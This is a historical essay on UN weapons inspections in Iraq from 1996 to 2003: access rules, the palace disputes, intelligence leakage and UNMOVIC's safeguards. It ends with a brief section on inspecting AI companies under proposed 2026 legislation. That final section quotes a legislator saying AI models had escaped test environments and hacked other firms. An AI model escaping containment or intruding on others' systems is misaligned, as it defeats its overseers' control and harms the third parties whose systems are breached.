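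Aziz told Ekéus by telephone that there had been confusion on both sides, and he offered a visit that he would attend himself. A special team went on 21 July. According to UNSCOM's next report, the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996), issued in October, the compound belonged to the Special Republican Guard and handled transport and communications. Iraqi officials conceded that vehicles had moved near it in a way that might have looked suspicious, but said the vehicles were carrying concrete pillars similar in size and shape to Scud missiles.

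UNSCOM asked when the pillars had moved, where they had come from and where they were now. Inspectors later accounted for all but two of Iraq's imported Scuds, so the story may have been true, but UNSCOM could not confirm or disprove it from a visit made five days late and by appointment.

In August 1996 Aziz asked UNSCOM to stop searching for the concealment mechanism, at least temporarily, but Ekéus refused (Ekéus, 1996, *Letter dated 3 September 1996 from the Executive Chairman*). In June 1997 Iraq denied inspectors entry to three more sites, and Aziz sent a long letter about sovereignty and national security, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

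### Butler's revision

In December 1997 Butler told Aziz that the modalities "had not worked". The United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) lists the changes Aziz accepted. The chief inspector and the senior Iraqi present would settle the size of the entry team case by case, in proportion to the site. Iraq would shorten the waits at gates and roadblocks. As soon as Iraq declared a site sensitive, the chief inspector could go in with a minder to make sure nobody moved or burned anything.

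The third change fixed the main problem of 1996. If an inspector gets inside within minutes, the host can still argue about how many others may follow, but it cannot use the argument to gain time to remove material. But Aziz kept an exception for what he called the most secret rooms. No inspector would ever enter them, and Iraq would decide which rooms they were.

A month later Butler reported definite improvements to the Council in the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998). He wrote that Iraq had admitted more than four inspectors on a few occasions and that the waits were shorter. Aziz had assigned the head of Iraq's monitoring agency to accompany teams that might want to visit sensitive sites, along with two officials who had the authority to get the teams in at once.

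The problems now arose after inspectors had entered a site. Iraqi minders asked chief inspectors about their colleagues' nationality and expertise and what the team was looking for. In some places, Iraqi staff went through the building ahead of the inspectors, possibly to "cleanse" it. Aziz said the questions were the natural curiosity of people who had known each other for years. Butler replied that such conduct could make the right of entry worthless.

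In February he said that Ekéus had not written a bad document and blamed the failures of 1996 on how Iraq had applied it, according to the United Nations' *Press Briefing* (1998). That was generous to Ekéus, because although Iraq did abuse the delay, the original text allowed one without putting an inspector inside.

### The Ba'ath Party office

The revised rules failed publicly on 9 December 1998, three weeks after inspectors returned following a break in Iraq's cooperation. A team arrived unannounced at a Baghdad building that Iraq said was a headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Butler said he had solid evidence that it held banned material. Iraq declared the building sensitive and invoked the 1996 procedures, which limited the number of inspectors.

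In *The Iraq Crisis*, Butler (1998) argued that those limits no longer applied. He wrote that they had prevented effective inspections and that he and Aziz had agreed on new ones a year earlier. He had told the chief inspector to take in whatever the inspector thought a credible search required. Iraqi officials then demanded a formal letter listing what the team was looking for. The inspectors had no such list and withdrew, according to Usborne (1998) in *Iraq bars UN team from party offices*.

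Hussam Amin, the head of Iraq's monitoring agency, accused UNSCOM of manufacturing a crisis. Lakhdar Brahimi, an aide to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, called an unannounced inspection there "a bit provocative". Three days later, according to Reuters' *UNSCOM inspectors resume full-scale operations in Iraq* (1998), Iraq's information minister said he foresaw no problems if the inspectors followed the modalities.

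Neither side's position quite fit what Butler and Aziz had agreed. Aziz had given up the fixed cap, so Iraq could not insist on four inspectors. But the revision required the senior Iraqi to agree to the number, so Butler could not leave it to his chief inspector alone. Requiring agreement at the site gave Iraq a veto, though this had not been apparent during a month of satisfactory practice.

Iraq had no grounds for demanding the letter, because neither the 1991 terms nor either version of the modalities, as Butler and Aziz described them, required UNSCOM to list what it was looking for. Iraq would have known from such a list what to move. It may have had an innocent reason for the refusal, since a former official later said that Saddam Hussein feared inspectors would help American bombers find him. But nobody at the gate could tell whether Iraq refused for that reason or because it feared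 what inspectors would find.

The same team asked to enter five other places and got into all of them. Iraq had emptied one, a former headquarters of the Special Security Organization, and would not tell the inspectors where the contents were. Iraq had also prepared the management offices of the military industries, and the team concluded that Iraq had expected the visit. Butler cancelled the rest of the programme.

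### How the palaces became a separate category

Iraq had stopped inspectors on a road through presidential land in 1996, but it did not define presidential sites as a category until the end of 1997. In late October 1997 it tried to bar American inspectors, and UNSCOM's work stopped for three weeks until a Russian initiative ended the standoff. Within days Iraq warned that it would close sites reflecting its sovereignty, according to Diamond and Leklem in *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*.

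In December Aziz divided the country into five categories. Inspectors could visit ordinary factories and military camps freely, and national security sites under the modalities. They needed the owners' permission to enter private homes and had to make their own arrangements with foreign companies and embassies. They could never enter or fly over presidential and sovereign sites.

Butler asked whether special arrangements might make inspections of this last group acceptable, and Aziz said no arrangement could. Butler then asked for a map so that the Council could judge the size of the exclusion. Aziz refused because a map would help the United States bomb the sites. He said he would supply one only if the Council's president guaranteed in writing that this would never happen.

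Butler objected that permanent sanctuaries would give Iraq many places to hide things later, and said he had reason to want to search some of the places in the category. But he said he had no grounds for reporting that Iraq had moved banned items into the palaces while the inspectors were away, according to the United Nations' *Press Briefing* (1997).

Aziz asked Butler in January whether he believed that Iraq would keep anthrax or VX in the president's homes. He added that if it had, it would surely have moved them by now, given the furore. His question did not answer Butler's point about the future, but his second remark was a fair warning that a visit arranged after months of public argument would prove little.

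At that meeting Aziz narrowed the presidential category to eight compounds in four provinces but kept ministry headquarters closed to inspectors. Butler proposed special procedures for the buildings where the president lived and worked, and the ordinary rules for sensitive sites for the warehouses and security buildings around them. Aziz made no promises but offered to discuss the subject again in April if access was by then the only obstacle to lifting sanctions. He also said that Iraq was ready to face war. A week earlier Iraq had stopped Scott Ritter's inspection team by not sending its escorts, AP reported from Baghdad.

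By mid-February the United States and its allies had assembled over 30,000 military personnel, 20 warships and 400 combat aircraft. Annan sent surveyors, led by Staffan de Mistura, to the eight disputed presidential compounds and reported their findings to the Council in *Letter dated 27 February 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998). The compounds covered about 31.5 square kilometres, about a third of it artificial lakes. Most of the buildings were guesthouses and villas. Only the Republican Palace compound in Baghdad had large office buildings and a military headquarters.

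The surveyors, two of whom came from UNSCOM, took 523 photographs and entered whichever buildings they wished. Iraq had told Butler that no outsider would inspect these sites under any circumstances, but it admitted Annan's mission within weeks, when an attack was perhaps days away.

### The memorandum and its procedures

Annan and Aziz signed a memorandum in Baghdad on 23 February, and Annan sent the text to the Council in *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998). Iraq again promised immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access everywhere, and UNSCOM again undertook to respect Iraq's concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity. At the eight presidential compounds, senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors, under a commissioner whom Annan would appoint. Existing procedures would still apply in the rest of the country.

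Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the US Senate, said it was always possible to get a deal "if you give enough away". According to the news agency IPS, a Washington Post editorial objected that a new bureaucracy would inspect the palaces in place of Butler's proven one. Butler replied that he was entirely satisfied, and said the diplomats were observers rather than chaperons and would watch the behaviour of both sides.

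The detailed procedures of 9 March support him, at least on paper. They are in Annan (1998), in *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General*:

- The chairman of UNSCOM or the head of the IAEA decided whether to enter a presidential site, and when.
- The commissioner notified Iraq at a time they chose, and there was no minimum period of notice.
- At least two diplomats went with each team, but the inspectors' own leader was in charge and could split the team up.
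- The team had to consider any Iraqi objection to entering a particular building, then decided for itself.
- The diplomats reported to the commissioner, who could take a matter to Annan.

These rules kept the inspectors' legal powers and allowed surprise, which the 1996 modalities had weakened. But the last rule let Iraq bypass the chief inspector.

### A thousand buildings in eight days

Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who headed the UN's disarmament department, became the commissioner. He brought 20 senior diplomats, each from a different country. Duelfer led about 71 inspectors from 17 countries. They visited the eight compounds between 26 March and 2 April. *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998) contains a report by each man.

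The inspection of the presidential sites was a baseline survey, a first record of what each building was for, which later inspectors could use to spot changes. Duelfer stressed that it was neither a search nor a surprise. Iraq had more than a month to prepare. The team looked into some 1,000 buildings in eight days, so each of its three entry teams had about 40 a day. They checked documents and computers only occasionally, to establish that they could.

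The inspectors found no documents or computers outside Baghdad, and only a few in government offices in the city. Iraq had even cleared the area of the Republican Palace that it said belonged to the president. Officials said they had expected an air strike, which was believable after the military build-up of February. Clearing the sites would also have removed anything banned, so Duelfer concluded that later visits mattered more. He reported that the team had not been looking for prohibited material and found none.

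Dhanapala's report was favourable. He described relations between inspectors and Iraqis as correct, and wrote that both sides had shown professionalism and restraint. Aziz attended most of the visits, along with the oil minister and the president's secretary, so they could settle disputes on the spot. When nobody could find a key, the Iraqis were often ready to break down doors, including steel ones.

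Duelfer agreed that cooperation had been satisfactory and the diplomats useful, but he foresaw trouble in three areas. One was the diplomats' neutrality. He wrote that in a few cases they argued with UNSCOM's experts and took Iraq's side, and that Iraq sometimes seemed to raise spurious issues to put the experts on the defensive. Such incidents became less common as the mission went on, but he expected them to return during real no-notice inspections.

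Duelfer also worried about Iraq appealing over the inspectors' heads. When Iraq refused to let UNSCOM photograph the compounds from a helicopter, he would not proceed without the pictures. Iraqi officials stopped discussing it with him and went to Annan's representatives, then to Annan himself. Annan backed the inspectors and Iraq gave way. Dhanapala described the dispute as resolved by negotiation on site and did not mention the appeal. Duelfer thought the appeal might have changed the relationship between Iraq and UNSCOM, because any future chief inspector would wonder whether the Secretary-General would support him.

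Iraq also insisted on a diplomat in every building, which the procedures did not require. This caused no difficulty with 20 diplomats present, but for a surprise visit UNSCOM would have had to bring several to Baghdad first, and their arrival would have revealed the plan.

His third worry was whether the inspectors could return. The memorandum referred to "initial and subsequent entries", which UNSCOM took to mean access throughout long-term monitoring and Iraq took to mean a limited number of visits. Duelfer asked for a clause requiring Iraq to give 24 hours' notice if it altered a compound's boundaries. Amer Rashid, the oil minister, objected that this would imply a continuing right of access, and Duelfer agreed to drop it. On Iraq's reading, the palaces would have become sanctuaries again after the visits ended, an outcome Butler had objected to in December.

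### What Iraq wanted to protect

The two reports contain the best evidence of which parts of an inspection frightened Iraq. Iraqi officials objected repeatedly to general aerial photography, which they thought unnecessary because UNSCOM already had U-2 pictures. They also objected to satellite positioning instruments, detailed sketches and floor plans, and unlimited access to state papers and computers. They worried about who would see the information, and the inspectors answered that it was totally safe in UNSCOM's hands.

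Iraq had reason to fear that information gathered for inspections could also be used for bombing. Satellite coordinates and a floor plan can help an inspector find a room again or an air force hit it. In the same month as the visits, the US National Security Agency took over the commission's radio intercepts. Aziz had refused to hand over a map in December because the Americans might use it for bombing. Two months later, Annan's staff put better maps from the February survey, along with satellite coordinates and photographs, in a room at UN headquarters where delegations, including the American one, could consult them on weekday afternoons.

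These objections show what useful limits might have looked like. Iraq had mostly stopped disputing whether inspectors could enter and was objecting to what they could carry away. A rule that kept coordinates and floor plans in a sealed store in Baghdad, for example, would have hindered the inspectors very little, provided they could consult the store on their next visit. At Radwaniyah, the largest compound, UNSCOM and Iraq did reach a compromise on positioning instruments, and at two sites in Baghdad the instruments then settled disagreements about boundaries. But the two sides made such arrangements on the spot, and UNSCOM refused to treat the compromise as a precedent because it regarded the instruments as standard equipment.

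The modalities limited how many people could enter and how soon. The memorandum added diplomats, which addressed Iraq's concern for its dignity and gave it witnesses to the inspectors' conduct. Neither arrangement determined who could read the inspectors' notes after they left. Saddam Hussein expected to be bombed, and this risk concerned him most.

### Why finds are a poor measure

The three arrangements can't be ranked by what inspectors found under each. Iraq had almost certainly destroyed its weapons stocks in 1991, so even a perfect search would have found none, whichever rules applied.

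A better measure is what an empty search tells the inspectors. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that a compound holds banned equipment, and *d* the chance that the search would find it if it were there. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that something is hidden falls to:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that *p*, the chance that the site holds the equipment, is 50 per cent. If a prompt, well-guarded search would find the equipment four times out of five, an empty result lowers the chance to about 17 per cent. If a month's warning cuts the search's success rate to one time in ten, an empty result lowers the chance only to about 47 per cent. Iraq, if it was innocent, therefore also had an interest in surprise, because an empty building was strong evidence only when Iraq had not had time to empty it.

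Whether inspectors found documents is a slightly better test of the limits than whether they found weapons, because Iraq still had some documents. While the modalities were in effect, inspectors found a Special Security document in 1997 and others in March 1998. They found nothing similar at the presidential sites, but those visits were meant to survey the buildings, which Iraq had cleared beforehand.

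### Entry gained, surprise lost

| Search | Rules | Entry | Delay or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | No standing limits | All 14 sites | 3 to 17 hours at five sites |
| June 1996 | No standing limits | Two of six sites | Iraq refused the other four |
| July 1996 | Modalities | One sensitive site, and a second by appointment | Five days at the second |
| March–April 1998 | Memorandum | All eight presidential compounds | More than a month |
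| December 1998 | Revised modalities | Five of six sites | Iraq had emptied or prepared at least two |

Inspectors had their best record of entry under the memorandum and their worst in June 1996, when no agreed limits applied. This comparison makes agreed limits look more effective than they were. Butler had offered Aziz special arrangements for the palaces in December and again in January, and Aziz had refused both times. The main differences in February were the warships and Annan's presence. The diplomats probably made it easier for Iraq to give way without humiliation, but there is no sign that it would have given way for them alone.

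The modalities also had little effect on whether Iraq admitted inspectors. Iraq refused access to sites both before and after they were introduced. Aziz told Butler in January 1998 that when Iraq blocked an inspection, it did so for political reasons and accepted the consequences. When Iraq was willing to admit a team, the revised modalities improved on the 1996 version by shortening the wait and letting more people in.

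Each improvement in access came with some loss of surprise. In March 1996 the inspectors got into every site, but only after hours of delay, when they could guard the perimeter but not the documents inside. By December 1998 Iraq mostly let them in quickly, but it seems to have known where they were going. UNSCOM saw nearly all of the presidential palaces but could conclude almost nothing from the visits except where the buildings were.

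The memorandum's procedures might have produced better results. They let UNSCOM choose when to inspect and required no minimum notice to Iraq, so a team with two diplomats already in Baghdad could have arrived at a palace unannounced. UNSCOM did not try this in the four weeks of inspections that ended in December 1998.

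## Did the spying end the inspections?

The last four weeks of inspections ended on 16 December 1998, when Richard Butler pulled his staff out of Iraq just before an American and British attack. The Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported the eavesdropping three weeks later, so their reports cannot have caused the breakdown. The eavesdropping itself could still have contributed. Iraq may have stopped cooperating because it already believed the inspectors were spies, and Washington may have been more willing to bomb because of what it had overheard.

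### From the August suspension to the air strikes

Iraq stopped the search for hidden weapons on 5 August and the monitoring of declared sites on 31 October. According to UNSCOM's April 1999 record to the Security Council, Butler told the Council on 4 November that he could no longer give it any assurance that Iraq was complying. A week later he moved his staff to Bahrain for their safety. On 14 November President Clinton called off an attack with an hour's notice because Iraq had offered to resume inspections, according to the Deseret News *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998). Eighty-six inspectors went back on 17 November.

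In his letter announcing the reversal, Tariq Aziz cited sanctions as the reason for Iraq's conduct. The Council had offered a comprehensive review of what Iraq had done to disarm, and Aziz complained that its plans gave Iraq no clear prospect of a fair decision under paragraph 22, the clause on lifting the oil ban. UNSCOM's summary of the letter contains no complaint about spying.

The Council said it would hold the review once Annan had confirmed that Iraq was cooperating fully. Butler therefore spent the next month testing Iraq's promise, and he reported on 15 December. Most visits to monitored sites had gone well, Butler wrote, but he listed these failures among others:

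- Iraq answered only one of his requests for 12 sets of documents, with 64 pages that did not appear to contain what he wanted.
- It would not return the Air Force paper on chemical bombs that its officials had seized in July.
- Its minders refused to let a team photograph bombs, citing national security, and kept another team out of a building because it was a Friday.
- It blocked the search of the Ba'ath Party office and emptied or prepared two other sites.

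He concluded that Iraq had not provided the full cooperation it had promised, and that its conduct had prevented any progress on disarmament.

Critics thought Butler's report was a pretext for war. The media-criticism group FAIR quotes a Washington Post article of 17 December reporting that US officials had secretly consulted Butler about how to frame his conclusions. A diplomat told the Post that Butler could have used the same facts to report that inspectors had carried out about 300 inspections and met difficulties in five. Butler replied that the report "danced to no one's tune", according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group.

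The diplomat's figures cover visits but leave out the documents, which Butler considered the best hope of settling the open questions. The Council had also asked for unconditional and sustained cooperation, which Iraq had not given. But Butler's claim that there had been no progress was too strong. In early December a team showed Iraq evidence that it had imported bacterial growth media it had never declared, and Iraq then admitted the imports and revised its figures.

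Annan sent the report to the Council the same day with a letter, which the Iraq Inquiry reproduces, offering three options. The Council could decide that there was no basis for the review, give Iraq more time, or hold the review anyway to establish what UNSCOM had achieved since 1991. It had no chance to choose, because news of the first strikes arrived while it was discussing the reports, according to the Arms Control Association. The association also says the attack was ordered on 13 December, two days before Butler reported. Washington may have known roughly what he would write, but his finished report cannot have prompted the order.

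The attack, called Operation Desert Fox, lasted until 19 December. The two countries fired 415 cruise missiles and flew 650 sorties, and the Red Cross estimated that 30 to 40 people had died in and around Baghdad. Russia and China called the strikes illegal, while France accepted that Iraq's conduct had led to them. The United Nations' *Iraq Contends International Law Flouted* (1998) records that the Council was divided over whether members could use force without its consent.

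### Iraq did not expel the inspectors

On 18 December 1998 Gellman wrote in The Washington Post that Butler had ordered his staff to leave "in anticipation of a military attack". Many newspapers later wrote that Saddam Hussein had thrown the inspectors out. FAIR found this mistake seven times in The New York Times, which corrected it in February 2000, and at least five times in the Post.

The mistake was easy to make because Iraq had halted UNSCOM's work in October and refused to let the inspectors back after the bombing. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reported that refusal before the end of December, so the refusal also came before the January revelations. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq said it would discuss readmitting monitors only after the Council lifted sanctions.

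### What Iraq suspected beforehand

Iraq accused UNSCOM of serving Washington well before the breakdown. In August 1998 Aziz said that Butler and some of his colleagues "serve the American policies to maintain the sanctions on Iraq", in a statement quoted by the Acronym Institute. That month he also reportedly asked UNSCOM to move its headquarters from New York to Geneva or Vienna. IPS took the request as a sign that Iraq suspected the Americans of having too much influence.

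Iraq also had some published evidence of the eavesdropping before its second suspension. The Washington Post's first article on it appeared on 12 October (World Socialist Web Site, 1999), and Iraq halted the monitoring 19 days later. The article may have strengthened Iraq's case for the halt, but Iraq had stopped the searches two months earlier, and its main demand both times was an end to sanctions.

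Iraq's reversal in November is better evidence. It let the inspectors return when it faced an air strike. Its suspicions about them may have made it less willing to cooperate, but they were not enough to make it keep UNSCOM out under that threat.

### Inspection files and bombing targets

Washington's side of the story is less clear. On 17 January 1999 the defence analyst William Arkin, whom Annan's office had reportedly hired the year before, published the Desert Fox target list in The Washington Post, citing US Central Command and the Defense Department. The list had 100 targets in seven categories, and the strikes hit 87 of them.

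| Category | Targets | Hit |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences | 34 | 24 |
| Command and control, including five palaces | 20 | 18 |
| Security services that the Pentagon linked to hiding weapons | 18 | 18 |
| Weapons industry | 12 | 12 |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 |
| Economic (an oil refinery's pipework) | 1 | 1 |

Arkin argued that the real target was the regime, and he classed 49 of the 100 sites as regime targets. He based his argument on the target list and on exchanges with almost a dozen officers and analysts. The planners had picked out the barracks of individual Special Republican Guard battalions, the computer centre of the Special Security Organization and the office of Abed Hamid Mahmoud, the supposed head of the concealment committee. In 1991 the coalition had bombed only two installations connected with Saddam Hussein's protection, but these made up a fifth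 of the 1998 list.

His most serious claim was that the folders UNSCOM compiled for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for those that pilots and missile crews used in December. He also wrote that UNSCOM's cameras had monitored every suspected missile plant on the list, and that the commission had catalogued the equipment in them that Iraq could not replace. If so, the routine monitoring that Iraq had tolerated longest was as useful to the bombers as the searches of guard barracks.

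Arkin did not name the officers who told him this or reproduce a folder. The United States also had other sources, including satellites and defectors, and it had bombed Saddam's quarters at Radwaniyah in 1991, before UNSCOM existed. But officials had already conceded to Time that the listening devices recorded details of possible targets, and the guard units on the list were the ones UNSCOM had spent three years studying. Planners very probably used information from the inspections to help choose targets, but it is unknown how many they could have identified without it.

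Bombing the guards had an official justification. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Desert Fox* describes the main mission as striking military targets that helped Iraq to make, store, maintain and deliver banned weapons. The security services could count as such targets because UNSCOM had found that they hid weapons, just as their radios had counted as a proper subject for eavesdropping. An Iraqi official would have seen little difference between bombing them and attacking the government. The target list included Radwaniyah and the Republican Palace, whose buildings inspectors had recorded that spring despite Aziz's fear that maps would help American bombers.

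Arkin thought this information also made Washington more willing to attack. He wrote that officials concluded in October that military action was inevitable and might achieve something, and that the intelligence from UNSCOM convinced them that bombing Saddam's security apparatus would unnerve him. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, would accept only targets that planners had identified with a high degree of certainty. They could not find chemical or biological weapons sites that met this standard, but they had plenty of guard barracks and offices. The eavesdropping may therefore have helped to end the inspections by making an attack look more useful. But Arkin's account does not show that Clinton would have held back without it, and he had nearly attacked in November over Iraq's refusal to cooperate.

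Ritter blamed the bombing rather than the publicity. He told Weiner that with this attack "the U.S. killed UNSCOM".

### Why UNSCOM could not go back

The press reports mattered more after the inspections had ended. In March 1999, IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999) reported that the continuing air raids and the spy scandal had hardened Iraq's position, so that it now opposed even the monitoring it had recently asked for. It also reported that the scandal had damaged the inspectors' credibility so badly that the United States and Britain could no longer press for a return to the old arrangement. Russia was already calling for UNSCOM's abolition, according to Springer, and Butler said he would not seek another term after June.

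The former inspector Jonathan Tucker said in 2002 that two things had "lost the public relations war for UNSCOM": the revelation that Washington had used the commission for its own intelligence work, and reports that Butler worked closely with the Clinton administration (Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*). That is a fair judgement about UNSCOM's reputation, but Iraq had refused to readmit the inspectors before the revelations, and for almost three years it also refused to admit UNSCOM's successor.

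### The Amorim panel and Resolution 1284

On 30 January 1999 the Council set up three panels on Iraq under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN. The disarmament panel had 20 members, 14 of them from UNSCOM or the IAEA. It included Charles Duelfer, Butler's deputy, and Nikita Smidovich, who had led some of the most contested searches. In *Report of the First Panel* (Amorim 1999), the members agreed that UNSCOM and the IAEA had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes, and that complete verification might be impossible. They also noted that the search for the remainder might have reached an impasse.

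The panel proposed merging UNSCOM's searches for old weapons with its monitoring of factories. The commission had kept the two separate because it had expected to finish the searches first. Under the new system, monitors would also investigate the unresolved questions about old weapons. They would keep every right of access, including no-notice inspection, and the system would be "if anything, more intrusive" than before.

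Without mentioning the scandal directly, the members also recommended changes that would have made it harder to repeat:

- The UN should employ its own inspectors wherever possible and limit its use of people whose governments paid them.
- It should buy monitoring equipment independently, set specifications for every device, including power units, and have qualified people maintain it.
- Intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors, apart from the discussion needed to clarify it.
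- Nobody should use the monitoring system for any purpose the Council had not approved.

If UNSCOM had followed the rule on equipment in 1996, American technicians would have had less opportunity to hide antennas in the camera relays. The rule on intelligence would have prohibited the 1998 arrangement, in which the NSA kept most of the intelligence that UNSCOM's access produced. But the panel's members wrote that even the best system would be useless without Iraqi acceptance, and they left the Council to work out how to obtain it and get inspectors back into the country.

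The Council took up much of this advice in Resolution 1284 on 17 December 1999, which replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC kept all of UNSCOM's legal rights. The resolution also offered Iraq sanctions relief in return for cooperation, and required that the remaining tasks be "clearly defined and precise". UNMOVIC wrote in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) that it understood this requirement as protecting Iraq from new demands after it had met the old ones. Butler had refused to give Iraq a finite list of questions. His successors sorted about 100 open questions into 29 groups and suggested what Iraq could do about each, but did not finish the list until March 2003, days before the war.

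### How UNMOVIC kept its distance

Hans Blix, who had directed the IAEA until 1997, became UNMOVIC's chairman in March 2000. Under the plan the United Nations published the next month, most staff would be UN employees, who could not take instructions from any government. Outside specialists from a roster would join teams on UN contracts after training. Blix would have to personally approve any expert whose government paid their salary, and could do so only in special circumstances.

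All intelligence from governments would come in through Blix or a single office. The head of that office would judge whether each item was useful and share sensitive information only with Blix and the people he named. The flow had to be "one-way only". *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (Rice, 2000) connected this rule with the allegations of January 1999.

As an exception to the rule, UNMOVIC could talk to the agencies to clarify their information and tell them what it was particularly interested in. These conversations could reveal, for example, which factory an inspector was asking about, but David Kay had argued that tips would not improve unless inspectors corrected them. The plan kept this exchange small and put one office in charge of it, but could not eliminate it. A UN contract also could not guarantee that no inspector secretly worked for a government.

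The Council approved the plan quickly. Aziz repeated on 17 April that Iraq would not let inspectors return, even though the Council had removed UNSCOM, forbidden the intelligence practices Iraq complained about and offered to ease the sanctions. Iraq let them return only in the autumn of 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

### Sixteen weeks in Iraq

UNMOVIC's inspections ran from 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003. Its teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which inspectors had never visited before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA carried out another 237 inspections at 148 sites. By the end of February, UNMOVIC had 202 people from 60 nations in Iraq, including 84 inspectors.

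UNMOVIC had much better access than UNSCOM. In UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), Blix wrote that all the inspections so far had been without notice and that Iraq had opened the sites promptly in virtually every case. His teams had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming. In January, Cortright, Millar and colleagues (2003) noted in *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* that the inspectors had also entered the palaces.

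Iraq was slower to help in other ways. It did not agree to flights by surveillance aircraft until 10 February. UNMOVIC asked to interview 54 scientists in private, but only 14 gave such interviews. Iraq's December declaration ran to more than 12,000 pages but contained little new about its old weapons.

Inspectors supervised the destruction of 72 Al Samoud 2 missiles, which Iraq had declared but which exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres. They also found 231 illegally imported missile engines and 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical agents. At a burial site, Iraq dug up the remains of 104 of the R-400 bombs it said it had destroyed in 1991. Together with those UNSCOM had recovered, these accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs Iraq said it had filled with biological agents.

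In June 2003 Blix told the Council that he had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned weapons programmes, and no significant quantities of banned items. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reports that the list of unaccounted items was no shorter, but that Blix said it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that they still existed. The American search led by Duelfer later supported him. UNSCOM had much closer links with intelligence agencies, but its suspicions in 1998 had been further from the truth.

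### Was UNMOVIC weaker?

UNMOVIC's critics expected it to be weaker than UNSCOM. A Washington Post editorial in February 2000 called it a weaker team and wrongly said Saddam had kicked out the old one. That July, de Messieres's summary of a Washington Institute discussion reported that some Security Council members were pressing Blix not to hire experienced arms-control professionals, to placate Iraq. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by the time Blix published his plan. In *Anticipating Inspections*, an Arms Control Today interview from about the same time, Blix said he had spoken to some national intelligence agencies but there had been "nothing significant" so far.

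The agencies did help once inspections began. About a dozen countries supplied information, and UNMOVIC used much of it to plan its visits. The United States flew the U-2 for UNMOVIC, as it had for UNSCOM, and France now flew surveillance missions too. But Blix told the Council on 7 March that he would rather have twice as much high-quality information about sites than twice as many inspectors (Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*).

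He was complaining about the quality of the intelligence, which closer ties would not necessarily have improved. Intelligence agencies had told him that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons and hidden underground plants. His inspectors examined trucks and used ground-penetrating radar but found neither. The weapons did not exist, so the agencies could not have told UNMOVIC where to find them.

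The critics may still have been right that UNMOVIC would have struggled against a government that was really hiding an arsenal. UNSCOM got the tip about the gyroscopes in the Tigris through its close relations with Israel, and it found documents that Iraq had denied having when it searched the security services. UNMOVIC received few new documents of any value. Its 16 weeks in Iraq are not enough to tell whether it was less skilled at finding them or few were left.

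The comparison also cannot show how much the new rules improved access. Blix thought the easier access "may well be due to the strong outside pressure". American and British forces were gathering for an invasion, and Saddam had ordered his officials to open everything. The closest parallel is UNSCOM's last month in 1998, when Iraq also faced the threat of attack. Iraq let UNSCOM in but blocked one search and emptied buildings before others. It did much less of this in 2002 and 2003, but by then the UN had changed the inspectors' rules and Washington was threatening to overthrow the government rather than bomb it for a few days. Either change could explain the difference.

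The new rules did not protect inspections from an American decision to attack. The UN again withdrew its staff from Iraq on 18 March 2003, and the war began the next day. The withdrawal was orderly and had Iraq's full cooperation, according to Blix (2003) in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*.

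## Trusting inspectors inside AI laboratories

UNMOVIC's rules on staff, equipment and intelligence dealt with problems that anyone sending inspectors into an AI company would also face. The main difference is that the secrets an inspector could steal include a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. A company sets these numbers by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, but anyone who copies them has the model. A competitor could also use the company's code and methods to build the next model.

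### Proposals in late 2026

Of the bills before the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act would put officials closest to AI companies' work. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published it as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before their release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave testing to independent organisations. Congress has not passed any of the three bills.

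Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, explained her support for the bill in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She said the industry was regulating itself even though its models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other firms.

A 2025 bill focused on files rather than people. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would have required developers to give code, training data and weights on request to a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers that refused would have faced a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

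For now, companies grant access voluntarily. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day government review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the official body that assesses new models. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

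In December six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

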